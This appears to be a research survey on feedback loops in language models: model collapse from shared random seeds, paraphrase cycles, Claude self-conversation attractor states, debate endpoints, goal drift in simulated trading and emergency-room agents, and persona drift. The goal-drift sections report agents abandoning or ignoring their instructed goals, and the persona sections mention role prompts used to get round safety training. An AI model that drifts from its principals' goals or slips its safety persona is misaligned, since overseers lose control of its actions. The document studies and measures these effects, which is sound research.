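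The way a model generates text can introduce such a bias. Many developers sample at a temperature below 1, which favours tokens that are already likely. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, so two options with probabilities of 60% and 40% become 69% and 31%. If each later model learns these proportions perfectly and samples in the same way, the first option rises to 84% and then 96%. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that when synthetic data replaced the old data, the error rose faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.

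### Replayed random numbers

In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) found another source of directed drift in the software that generates the text. They used vLLM, a program for running language models. At each position, vLLM draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary from an exponential distribution with mean 1. It divides each token's probability by its random number and outputs the token with the highest result. This selects every token with exactly the right probability.

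A developer can make a run repeatable by setting a seed, which fixes the sequence of random numbers. But if the developer sends a batch of prompts with a single seed, vLLM uses the same random numbers for all of them. A token with an unusually small number at the twentieth position is then more likely to be chosen at that position in every text in the batch.

If a token has probability p and its random number is x, it is chosen in a share e^(−x(1−p)/p) of the texts, averaged over the other tokens' numbers. With p = 10% and x = 0.05, this share is 64%. If training on these texts closes a fifth of the gap between 10% and 64%, the token's probability rises to 21%. If later generations use the same random numbers, the token is chosen in 83% of the next generation's texts, and training raises its probability to 33%, then to 45% a generation later. With new random numbers in every generation, the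 average change would be zero. A token at 10% would gain probability only about 23% of the time, but its gains would be larger than its losses.

In this simplified model, reusing a random number of 0.05 creates stable fixed points at 0% and 100% and an unstable one at about 1.1%. A token that starts above the unstable point rises to 100%, and one that starts below it falls to 0%. The token's share would follow a random walk if the noise were fresh each time, but reusing the noise makes it drift in one direction.

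Liu and Han tested this with eight language models of 1 to 4 billion weights. In each generation, a model continued 4,200 openings of Wikipedia paragraphs. A filter kept 2,100 of the results, and they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on those, so only text passed from one generation to the next. They measured diversity as the number of distinct four-word sequences divided by the total number.

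The table shows the diversity of two models after three generations under four rules for setting seeds. Diversity started at about 0.98 when the batch shared a seed and at 0.999 when each prompt had its own.

| Seeds | Shared by the batch | Reused in every generation | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One seed throughout | yes | yes | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| One new seed per generation | yes | no | 0.96 | 0.98 |
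| One fixed seed per prompt | no | yes | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Independent seeds | no | no | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Diversity collapsed quickly only when the random numbers were both shared and reused. Liu and Han ran all four rules on just these two models, but they compared the first and last rules on all eight. In seven models, diversity fell to between 0.045 and 0.38 with one seed throughout, but stayed at 0.98 or above with independent seeds. The eighth, SmolLM2-1.7B, lost little diversity under either rule.

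By the third generation, every text from StableLM-2-1.6B contained the same phrase, built around a string of capitalised words that occurred in none of the prompts. Random sampling had produced the phrase in two texts before any training, and repeated training on the model's own output spread it to the rest. When Liu and Han gave the third-generation model a separate seed for each prompt, diversity recovered to 0.82, but the phrase still appeared in 46% of the texts because training had encoded it in the weights.

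Changing the shared seed each generation removes the drift's consistent direction, but the steps remain very large. In the simplified model, the variance of a rare token's probability grows about a thousand times faster than with 2,100 independent samples, as if each generation contained only about two independent samples. Over eight generations, one phrase reached 15% of the texts in StableLM-3B and another reached 30% in Minitron-4B. Liu and Han recommend a different seed for every prompt and generation.

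The simplified model does not predict which systems are most vulnerable. In a larger test of 13 language models, those whose first texts shared the most openings kept the most diversity, the opposite of what the simplified model suggests. At a temperature of 0.7, the two StableLM models showed no fast collapse. Most of the results come from a single run per setting, with small models and one training recipe.

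### What this means for earlier reports

Theory predicts that sampling errors accumulate gradually, but some experiments have reported repeated phrases within a few generations. Reusing the same random numbers can explain such a difference, though Liu and Han checked only one earlier study for this problem. In that study, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemma-2-27B on its own output. Their script sent 64 identical empty prompts at a time with the same random seed, and in a test this setup returned every text 64 times. In the data they released for one generation, three quarters of the rows contained texts that appeared 54 to 60 times. Liu and Han do not estimate how much this affected the study's conclusions.

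The result of the original experiment by Shumailov and colleagues probably has a different explanation. They generated text with beam search, which keeps the five most probable continuations at each step instead of drawing tokens at random, so there were no random draws to replay. But beam search is itself biased towards probable text. Penalising repeated phrases did not help and roughly doubled the perplexity.

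Independent seeds do not prevent every kind of decline. Three of Liu and Han's eight models became incoherent within three generations, while the text from the other five changed only slowly. By the end, 93% of Granite-3.3-2B's texts contained long runs of brackets and punctuation. Its diversity score still stayed near 1 because no two texts were alike, so a developer who tracked only repeated phrases would have missed the decline.

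### When people choose the outputs

People often select which outputs to publish or train on. In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) analysed a loop in which raters repeatedly choose one of K candidates from the current model. The raters have different tastes and choose inconsistently, but they tend to choose candidates with higher average ratings. The next model learns from the chosen outputs, sometimes mixed with data from a fixed reference source.

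Without reference data, the average rating rises in every round, and the model converges to the top-rated outputs in their original proportions. The raters intend this directed drift, but its end point can depend on tiny differences in ratings. For example, a model might give two answers equally often, with raters giving them weights of 1.01 and 1. If K is very large, each round multiplies the odds of the first answer by 1.01, and after 1,000 rounds they are about 21,000 to 1. If the weights were swapped, the odds would favour the second answer by the same amount.

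Reference data make the outcome much less sensitive to the weights. If 10% of the training data are always reference data containing both answers equally often, the first answer settles at about 52%, and swapping the weights changes this to 48%. Without reference data, the same swap changes it from nearly 100% to nearly 0%.

Zhao and colleagues proved that when raters compare a limited number of candidates, K, the loop converges to a single fixed point if the share of reference data is above (K − 1)/K. That is more than half for two candidates and more than 90% for ten. Whether the loop always converges with a smaller share is an open question. With unlimited candidates, any positive share is enough if the reference source is the original model and the top-rated outputs have a positive probability under it. These results assume infinitely large training sets, so they leave out sampling noise.

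### Models that train on one another

Developers also train models on the output of other companies' models. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) represents this as a network in which each model learns from its own real data and from a weighted mixture of models' outputs, which may include its own.

Their stability condition combines the weights of these links with an amplification factor for each model, which is an upper bound on how strongly the model responds to a small change in the synthetic data it receives. When a model learns only the mean of a bell curve, the factor is the synthetic share of its data, which is 0.9 in the earlier example with 10 real values out of 100. More sensitive models can have factors above 1.

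Suppose two models take all their synthetic data from each other and have factors of 2 and 0.3. A disturbance that goes once round the loop is multiplied by at most 0.6, so it dies out even though one of the models amplifies it. If the second factor were 0.6, the product would be 1.2 and the disturbance would no longer be guaranteed to die out. The condition applies only near a fixed point, and Wei and colleagues do not prove that every network has one.

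A stable network of models can still lose variety. Suppose two models have real data with means of 0 and 1, and each trains half on its own real data and half on the other's output. The means of their outputs settle at 1/3 and 2/3, so the gap shrinks to a third of its original size. Wei and colleagues prove an upper limit on the differences that remain at a fixed point, and report that experiments with simple artificial data and small images agree with their analysis.

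Shared random numbers can also link the models in a network. Liu and Han had three models contribute equally to a shared training set. With one seed throughout, the set's diversity fell to 0.45 in three generations, although one of the three models stayed above 0.95. With independent seeds, the set's diversity remained at 0.999. Models that number their tokens identically even produced the same phrases, because the random numbers depend on the seed, the position and the token's number, but not on the model. Wei and colleagues' condition does not cover this collapse, because it assumes that each model learns from the others' exact distributions, without sampling noise.

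## Language models that read and answer their own text

A language model with frozen weights can still drift if its output becomes its next input. A user might ask it to rewrite its last answer again and again, or a developer might connect two copies so that each answers the other. Unlike the loops in the previous section, these involve no training. The state is the text, and the update rule is the model together with its prompt and sampling settings.

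When a model repeatedly rewrites a text, it usually sees only the latest version, but in a conversation it reads the whole transcript before each reply. The transcript grows with every turn, so the model's input can never exactly repeat. Only features of the recent replies, such as their topic, style or length, can settle.

Sampling also makes the update random. If every token always had some chance of appearing, any text could eventually lead to any other, and a conversation could always leave a topic it had settled on. Many set-ups exclude the least likely tokens, which can make it impossible to leave some topics. Even when leaving is possible, it may take far longer than any experiment lasts.

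### Fifteen rounds of paraphrase

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. They started from 1,000 English sentences, 300 English paragraphs and 400 Chinese sentences, and tested eight models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama and Qwen.

They measured change by edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements that turns one text into the other. Dividing this number by the length of the longer text, as is usual, gives a value between 0 and 1. Turning "kitten" into "sitting" takes three edits and the longer word has seven letters, so the distance after dividing is about 0.43.

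With repeated paraphrasing, each version came to resemble the one two rounds earlier, although even a short text has a vast number of possible paraphrases. For example, the seventh version of a sentence about the US Senate filibuster uses "safeguard" and "dominating", the eighth uses "protection" and "overpowering", and the ninth is the same as the seventh except for one added word.

The team scores this alternation as 1 minus the average distance between versions two rounds apart. English sentences scored 0.60 with Llama-3-70B, 0.81 with GPT-4o and 0.86 with Qwen2.5-7B. A text that had stopped changing would also score close to 1, so the distance between consecutive versions is needed to tell the two cases apart. In one test with GPT-4o-mini, versions two rounds apart differed by 0.33 on average, while a direct paraphrase differed from its source by 0.68, so the text was alternating, though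 not perfectly.

A simplified case shows why the cycle has two steps. Suppose every pair of texts has a score for how naturally one paraphrases the other, the same in both directions, and the language model always chooses the text that best fits the current one. If it turns A into B, A fits B just as well as B fits A, so the next step leads either back to A or to a text that fits B even better. Because the number of texts is finite, the score can improve only a limited number of times, so the text eventually alternates between two versions, barring ties.

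The measurements are consistent with this. As the rounds went on, each version became highly predictable from the one before it, and the earlier version almost as predictable from the later one. When Wang and colleagues required each new version to differ from both of the previous two, the cycle had three steps.

The two-step cycle persisted when the team picked one of four prompts at random in each round, and when they alternated between four models from three developers. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.5 made the versions differ more, but they still alternated, and temperatures above 1.5 produced nonsense. The table shows how other changes affected the score for English paragraphs.

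| Change | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that demands varied words and sentence structures | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Synonyms for 5% of the text after every round | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Random insertions and deletions in 5% of the text | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Swapped words in 5% of the text | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The pattern also appeared when the models polished or simplified a text, and when they translated between English and Chinese. The translation task itself makes the language alternate, so the notable result is that the wording in each language hardly changed after about seven steps.

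In each round the team generated ten candidate paraphrases and kept the most probable, which removes much of the randomness and favours the cycle. Picking a candidate at random weakened the cycle with little loss of meaning. Someone who repeatedly asks a chatbot for a single paraphrase would therefore probably see a weaker cycle.

### Two copies of Claude in conversation

In May 2025, Anthropic described a stranger endpoint in the system card for its model Claude Opus 4, a report on testing released with the model. Anthropic's researchers connected two copies of the model, gave them minimal instructions, such as that they had complete freedom, and ran 200 conversations of 30 turns each.

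In 90% to 100% of conversations, the copies soon discussed consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and moved on to spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had turned to themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or nearly empty messages that represented silence. The word "consciousness" appeared about 96 times per conversation. Anthropic called this endpoint the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and reported that it had emerged without intentional training.

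Later accounts sometimes overstate the result. *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, a forum post, says that about 100% of open-ended conversations end in bliss. The system card's figure of 90–100% refers to the early discussion of consciousness, and the card gives no exact percentage for the spiritual ending. The averages also hide large differences between conversations. A spiral emoji appeared 15 times per conversation on average, or about 3,000 times in all, but 2,725 of those were in a single conversation.

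The ending also depended on making the copies continue the conversation. When they could stop at any time, they stopped after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but had typically not reached the spiritual language, emoji or silence.

The model also entered the same state without open-ended instructions. In automated alignment tests where it had a specific task or role, it did so within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions. In one of them, an auditing program was trying to elicit dangerous behaviour. The model began with plans for a hidden criminal network and ended with short lines in the style of Zen verse.

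### Later Claude models end elsewhere

Anthropic repeated the experiment with several models for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), again with 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model. The instructions were variations on "You may act freely in this open-ended context". The table gives the most common topic and ending for four models. The card shows the ending for Haiku 4.5 only in a chart, so the 65% in the table is an estimate from *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an online summary.

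| Model | Most common topic | Typical ending | Share with this ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Spiritual bliss | 32% |
| Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself | Single emoji | about 65% |
| Opus 4.6 | Whether the exchange is a performance | Single emoji | 57% |
| Mythos Preview | Uncertainty about its own experience | Circular talk about ending | 55% |

The bliss ending disappeared from the 4.5 generation onwards. Sonnet 4.6 resembled Opus 4.6, with 66% of its conversations shrinking to single emoji. Mythos Preview's conversations mostly stayed coherent, but the copies kept saying goodbye and announcing a last word, then carried on. Average emoji use per conversation fell from 1,306 for Opus 4.1 to 0.2 for Opus 4.5, then rose to 37 for Mythos Preview.

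How a conversation is set up also affects how it ends. *Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation* describes independent experiments in which two copies of a model disagreed about which of them was the assistant. Copies of Opus 4.6 soon addressed the human who had connected them, and in one case ended up repeating "hi". Copies of Sonnet 4.5 agreed to end the conversation but kept writing for dozens of exchanges, much like Mythos Preview in Anthropic's test.

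The newest models' behaviour is less clear. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, lists no section on self-conversations in its table of contents. Neither does Anthropic's September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

### Debates between different models

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models from several developers debate each other. Each debate lasted 20 turns and covered one of 20 topics, such as school uniforms or the death penalty, with one model assigned to support a position and the other to oppose it. Some debates paired two copies of the same model, and others paired different models.

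To compare where the debates ended, Ko and Geiping used an embedding, which turns each reply into a list of 384 numbers so that texts with similar content tend to lie close together. They then subtracted from each list the average for all replies on the same topic, to remove most of the topic's effect. A model has one endpoint per topic, which is the position of its final reply in the debate with its own copy.

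On average, the models' paths started close together and then separated. Ko and Geiping used a separation score to measure how distinct each model's endpoints were. The score is the average squared distance between the model's endpoints and those of the nearest other model, divided by the average squared distance of the model's endpoints from their own centre. Scores ran from 1.50 for Nvidia's Nemotron to 4.08 for Google's Gemini Flash.

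Ko and Geiping interpret any value above 1 as separation, but the score can't be below 1. If D is the distance between the centres of models A and B, and W is each model's spread (the denominator above), the score for A is

1 + (D² + W_B) / W_A

Two models with identical distributions of endpoints would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that. The published figures imply that the centre of Gemini Flash's endpoints is about 0.28 from that of the nearest other model, GPT-4o mini. Endpoints typically lie 0.27 from the centre for Gemini Flash and 0.38 for GPT-4o mini. The two groups could still be cleanly separate, because the spread is divided among many of the 384 dimensions, so the score does not show whether they overlap.

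Other results give better support for model-specific endpoints. Ko and Geiping grouped the endpoints by model and then by topic, and scored each grouping on a standard clustering measure that runs from −1 to 1. Grouping by model scored 0.07, and grouping by topic scored −0.03. The clustering by model is weak, but random relabelling rarely produced a score as high. Selected debates also ended in similar regions when they repeated them with three random seeds, and the models' endpoints still separated when both sides were neutral discussants.

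When different models debated, the two sides' final replies were on average 24% closer together than when each model debated its own copy. The reduction in distance ranged from 68% for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano to slightly below zero for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash. Some of this closeness may come from sharing a conversation, with the same examples and phrases.

To find out which side had moved, Ko and Geiping used debates on the same topic in which each model argued with a copy of itself. They drew a line from A's endpoint in these debates to B's, and measured how far along it A finished when it debated B, where 0 means no movement and 1 means all the way to B's endpoint. The average was 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano, which moved the most, and 0.27 for Claude Haiku 4.5, which moved the least. Haiku moved Nemotron, GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash about 0.5 further than they moved it. Against Qwen 3.5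 the difference was only 0.04, within the margin of error.

Part of this apparent pull would arise even if the models did not influence each other, because random variation in A's original endpoint changes both the start of the line and the movement measured from it. If A and B were the same model and their endpoints varied purely at random, the measure would average about ½. Repeating the debates between copies and applying the measure to the new endpoints would show how much of the reported pull is noise.

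The changes in style are easier to interpret. Another language model rated each reply for traits such as flattery and comments about the conversation itself. Haiku commented on the conversation far more often than the other models did, and its partners did so more than when they debated copies of themselves. GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 were among the models whose partners became more flattering. Across all the debates, direct rebuttals became rarer and agreement more common, so many models shared some of the changes in style.

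### Is "attractor" the right word?

If conversations repeatedly end the same way, that is some evidence for an attractor. But an attractor has to draw the system in from many starting points, and the conversations might all begin in much the same way. They might also still be changing when the experiment stops. The table compares what the three groups have tested.

| Test | Paraphrase | Claude with its copy | Debates |
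|---|---|---|---|
| Different starting points | 1,300 English texts, each with its own cycle | Varied instructions, plus audits with set tasks | 20 topics, with and without assigned sides |
| Return after a push | Edits in every round weaken the cycle but don't end it | Not reported | Not reported |
| Length of run | 15 rounds | 30 turns, or up to 50 in audits | 20 turns |
| Other measures of the text | Edit distance and predictability | Word counts, emoji counts and types of ending | A second embedding gives a similar picture |

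The paraphrase cycle has the strongest case for being called an attractor, because it persists under repeated disturbance, so something in the update must restore it. But paraphrases largely keep the meaning of the original, so different texts lead to different cycles, and the system has a very large number of attractors.

Conversations still need a test in which researchers change the text partway through and see whether the conversation returns to its earlier course. Researchers could copy a transcript at turn 20, replace several replies in the copy with material on another subject, and continue both versions many times. If the altered conversations came to resemble the unaltered ones, that would be evidence of a restoring force. Replacing only one of the 20 replies would be a weak test, because the other 19 could lead the model back. A stronger test would also remove the older text. A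 debate with a different model can't replace this test, because the other model's replies keep influencing the conversation until the end.

Longer runs would show whether the endings last. Suppose a conversation that has reached the bliss state has a 1% chance of leaving it at each turn. It would stay there for 100 turns on average, and if it entered at turn 20, it would still be there at turn 30 about 90% of the time. A temporary state could easily look permanent in an experiment of 30 turns.

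The debates appear not to have settled. From the first turn to the last, the spread of a model's replies across topics shrank for three models and grew for the other five, including both Claude models. The replies were still moving away from the original topic at turn 20. For those five models, the evidence fits directed drift at least as well as an attractor. Ko and Geiping use the cautious term "attractor-like".

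The second embedding, with 768 numbers per reply, makes it less likely that the result depends on one way of representing text. But both embeddings come from the same family of sentence encoders and may fail in the same ways. A different kind of measure, such as human judgements of which replies are alike, would be a more independent check.

### Rival explanations

One explanation is that each reply slightly exaggerates the one before. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025) compares the bliss state to an image generator repeatedly copying its own picture, which usually ends in a grotesque caricature of a Black person. A small bias towards diversity in each copy could add up to that result, and a small bias towards warmth or spirituality in each reply could add up to the bliss state.

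Whether a small bias grows depends on how strongly each reply reflects the previous one. The arithmetic is the same as for the lender's repeated retraining. If warmth starts at zero and each reply's warmth equals a fixed share of the previous reply's plus 0.05, it levels off at 0.5 when the share is 90%, but reaches 8.2 after 30 turns when the share is 110%. Nobody has measured this share for Claude, so we cannot yet use this explanation to predict which biases will grow or where they will stop. In Ko and Geiping's neutral discussions, the models' opinions levelled off at different values instead of becoming ever more extreme, so biases do not always keep growing.

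Another explanation is the character that developers give a model in training. Without a user or a task, the model's own habits would have more influence on the conversation. This would explain why conversations end differently for models from different developers and for different generations of Claude, and why models have favourite emoji. Anthropic leaves open whether these differences amount to personalities in any meaningful sense or are only trained habits of style.

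Character alone does not explain why the text becomes so extreme, since the same model writes ordinary replies at the start and usually stops well before the bliss state if it can. The argument may also be circular if the ending is the only evidence for the character. Wang and colleagues' two-step cycle survived when they alternated between models, so character is not needed for every kind of endpoint.

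The third explanation is loss of variety. Language models tend to repeat text already in their context, and each repetition makes the next more likely. Wang and colleagues attribute the cycles they observed to this kind of self-reinforcement. In the debates, vocabulary became less varied over time, and consecutive replies shared more wording.

Tests with a single copy of Mythos Preview, in which a user repeatedly sent only "hi", fit this account. The model typically invented increasingly elaborate stories for 50 to 100 turns, and then its replies shrank to one or two emoji or to "hi". The shrinking therefore does not require two copies that amplify each other's tone. However, the replies may have shrunk simply because the user gave the model little to write about.

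Self-reinforcement alone doesn't easily explain why so many conversations end the same way. A standard example of self-reinforcement is an urn with one red and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. The share of red balls eventually settles, but where it settles depends on the first draws, and any final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If conversations worked like this, they would get stuck on different themes. A common theme requires some bias that favours it, which could come from training.

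Loss of variety also fits some endings better than others. It describes the collapse into single emoji well, but Mythos Preview's circular goodbyes mostly stayed coherent, and the replies in the debates shared more words without becoming more similar in meaning.

The three explanations are compatible. Training could supply a bias, the exchange could amplify it, and repetition could then keep the text from changing. Experiments could measure how much each contributes. Running the same conversations with versions of one model from before and after its character training would show how much of the ending comes from that training. Rewording repeated phrases in the transcript without changing their meaning would show how much depends on repetition. To test amplification, researchers could measure how much warmer each reply is than the message it answers, and check whether that difference predicts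 the tone at turn 30.

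## Goal and persona drift in long-running language model agents

A language model agent works through a long task by calling tools, such as a program that buys shares or runs code, and reading the results. Its weights are frozen, so any change in its behaviour comes from its context, which grows as the task goes on. In the self-conversations of the previous section, the models wrote nearly all of their context themselves. An agent's context also contains tool results and messages from users or other agents, so the update rule includes the agent's surroundings as well as the model.

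Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from the goal in its original instructions. Persona drift is a change in how the model presents itself. For example, an assistant that at first says it has no preferences may later claim to have a favourite programming language. The goal usually comes from a prompt and the persona mostly from training, so either can drift without the other.

### Measuring goal drift

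An agent that acts against its goal late in a run has not necessarily drifted, because it might have acted the same way at the start. The control for testing drift should be the same model on the same task, without the suspected cause.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. They instructed each agent to pursue a goal, such as maximising profit, while sending it emails and news stories in favour of a competing one, such as cutting emissions. In the control run, the agent had the same goal but received no such messages. An agent that invested 80% of its budget in line with the goal in the control run, and 60% when it received the messages, had a drift score of 0.2.

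This score has two weaknesses. Negative differences count as zero, so chance alone produces a positive average. If the share in each run varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, the average score would be about 0.03 without any drift. The score is also cumulative, so it can keep rising after the agent's behaviour has stopped changing. Suppose an agent has the same budget at every step, follows its goal for ten steps and then abandons it completely. Compared with a perfect control run, it scores 0.5 at step 20 and 0.67 at step 30.

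Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used the same trading task but scored the fund's position at each step:

drift = ½ − ½ × (aligned investment − misaligned investment) / total budget

The score is 0 if all the money serves the goal and 1 if all of it serves the competing goal. It can return to 0 if the agent recovers, so it can show whether drift is temporary.

### Pressure, length and earlier actions

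When the prompt only stated the goal, all four models that Arike and colleagues tested drifted under pressure, with final scores between 0.25 and 0.93. Telling the agents that this was their only goal greatly reduced the drift. In a harder test, the agents were told to pursue the competing goal first, as a temporary means to the main one, and then to switch back. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's new investments showed no drift in any of 240 runs, even after a first phase of more than 90,000 tokens, though the model sometimes failed to sell all its old shares. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of only 16 steps.

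Length alone does not explain these failures. When the researchers replaced the first phase with one equally long message that repeated a single token, most of the drift disappeared. They then restored the user messages but replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, and drift increased with the number of random replies. This suggests that agents tend to continue the pattern of their own earlier actions, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

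Menon and colleagues found that newer models resist direct pressure much better. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o mini drifted, while versions of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B showed close to zero drift. They then gave these models the history of a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted and had them continue it for ten steps, with the original goal still in the prompt.

Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further from the goal. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but often failed to return to it completely. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered reliably. In a longer test that included a change of goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift.

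Unlike the free conversations in the previous section, the pressure test checks whether behaviour returns after a push. Following the goal behaved like a stable fixed point for GPT-5.1, but the push was large enough to start directed drift in Qwen3-235B. Because the test used a single GPT-4o mini run as its history, it does not show how large a push each model can withstand.

Some of the remaining drift came from earlier investments. In the longer test, many models invested new money correctly but did not sell the old shares. An agent that inherits misaligned shares worth ten quarterly budgets and invests every new budget correctly would still have a drift score of 0.5 after ten quarters, down from 1. Such an agent is moving back towards its goal, but Menon and colleagues count the unsold shares as drift because the prompt told agents to use the whole budget, including money already invested.

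An agent that repeats its earlier actions can also appear to be following its goal under pressure, but it will fail when its instructions change. In another test, the researchers rewrote the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal immediately, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently continued with the old one.

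The results also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, agents had to put insured patients first while messages urged them to put the sickest first. Drift was the share of patient pairs ranked in the wrong order. After taking over from a drifting GPT-4o mini, every newer model except Qwen3-235B largely recovered. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a fund, but the models may also have had different preferences about the two goals.

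### A change of persona early in coding sessions

In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied persona drift in 57 real sessions, mostly programming work, donated by 29 people. To test a session without disturbing it, they copied its context at a chosen point, added an unrelated question to the copy, recorded the answer and discarded the copy. In one case, they asked the model for its favourite programming language. Another language model scored the answers from 0 (an unhedged personal opinion) to 3 (a fully assistant-like reply).

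The control was meaningless filler text with the same number of characters and the same division into turns as the real session. The drift gap is the score after filler minus the score after the real session. This comparison controls for length, but not for the fact that the real session has a meaningful task.

Ding and colleagues tested 23 models from ten organisations on one session of 9,643 steps. They averaged each model's scores over 12 points in the session, except for one model tested at a single point. The gap was at least 0.30 for 17 of the 23 models. The table shows five of them.

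| Model | Score after filler | Score after real session | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2.38 | 1.73 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 2.95 | 2.57 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |

The gap can be misleading on its own. GPT-4o scored higher after the real session than Haiku 4.5 did after filler. Opus 4.1 has no gap, but its score after filler was already so low that it had little room to fall. The session did change Opus 4.1's behaviour in a way the persona scores did not reflect. In a separate test that asked for a single command with no explanation, its answers were typically almost eight times as long after the real session as after filler.

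The change began at different times in different models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after one step, Haiku 4.5 reached 0.64 by step 5, and Sonnet 4.6 went from 0.04 at step 5 to 0.68 at step 25. Opus 4.1 showed no clear gap in the first 1,500 steps. Once a gap had appeared, it fluctuated without growing steadily. For most models, then, the persona shifted in the same direction early on and then levelled off.

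The larger set of 57 sessions supports this pattern. With Claude Sonnet 5, the average gap was 0.165, and it was slightly larger in the first third of a session than in the last. Most of these tests used only a limited window of the history, but the gap did not grow in a rerun with complete histories either. Compaction, in which the software replaces old context with a summary, made little difference. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects changed the answers about as much as the real history did. The effect therefore seems to come from the kind of text in the context rather than from a gradual build-up of events.

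The size of the gap depends on the judge. Sonnet 5's average gap ranged from −0.12 to 0.17 across five judges, so its drift may not be real. Differences between models are clearer. In later tests, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

Another limit of the 23-model comparison is that the session came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, so most models were continuing another model's transcript as if they had written it. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that this measures how style transfers from a foreign transcript, and that they did not test how each model drifts in its own session. Much of the measured effect could be a form of inherited drift in which models pick up another model's style rather than its goal.

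### Restating the role

Ding and colleagues also tested a short reminder that the model was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences or opinions about the user, along with an example of a one-line answer. On ten sessions with Sonnet 5, the reminder raised the average score from 1.54 to 2.91. Giving the same instructions twice, once before the session and once just before the question, raised it to 2.99. Unrelated exchanges of the same form, such as unit conversions, raised it to about 2, so part of the improvement came from the interruption itself.

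These scores overstate how far the reminder restores the original persona, because the reminder supplies the disclaimers that the judge rewards and also raised the scores of models that had not drifted. On four tests of strict output formats, Sonnet 5 passed 82% of the time without a reminder, 90% with it and 89% after unit conversions, so restating the role added almost nothing beyond the effect of the unit conversions.

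The reminder still worked about 100 messages later. Restating the session's original goal had a weaker effect on answers to the persona questions, and that effect faded. These questions did not measure progress towards the goal, so goal reminders may still keep an agent on its task.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the persona in a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers it uses to represent each token. They had three open models answer 240 questions both as themselves and in each of 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost or bard. For each model, they subtracted the average activations for the role-played answers from the average for the normal answers. The difference is a direction in activation space, which they call the Assistant Axis.

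Multiplying a reply's activations by this direction, number by number, and adding up the results gives the reply's position on the axis. To test whether the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues added a multiple of the direction to the activations while the models were writing. Shifting the activations away from the Assistant end made the models more likely to claim another identity, sometimes with a human name and life history. Larger shifts often produced a mystical, theatrical style, resembling the spiritual endings of Claude's conversations with itself.

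Lu and colleagues then followed the models through conversations of up to 15 turns, with other language models playing the users. The models stayed in their normal range in coding and writing conversations, but moved away from it when the user described emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. In a separate test, replies further from the Assistant end tended to precede more harmful answers. The role also mattered, since the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

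The latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far that position had moved since the previous reply. If drift were the sum of many small pushes, the message should predict the movement better than the position. The result suggests that the persona depends mostly on the current subject and carries over little from earlier turns. A conversation can therefore drift in one direction because the user's messages become steadily more personal.

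In one example, Qwen 3 32B played a broker who dealt in inside information. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its position returned to the Assistant range, and it refused the next harmful request about half the time. Lu and colleagues describe this as evidence of an Assistant attractor. But if the latest message mostly determines the position, ordinary questions would bring the Assistant persona back even without a restoring force.

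They also built an intervention called activation capping, which supplies a limit from outside. Let v be the axis scaled to length one, p the current position and τ the lowest position allowed. Whenever p is below τ, the method changes the activations to

new activations = old activations + (τ − p)v

If the threshold τ is 2 and the position p is 1.2, capping adds 0.8v, which moves the position to 2. A position of 3 stays unchanged. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that used a role to get round the model's safety training, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. In a replayed conversation, the capped version of Llama 3.3 70B recognised signs that a simulated user was suicidal, which the original had missed. None of the three models tested was a frontier model, and the method requires access to a model's activations.

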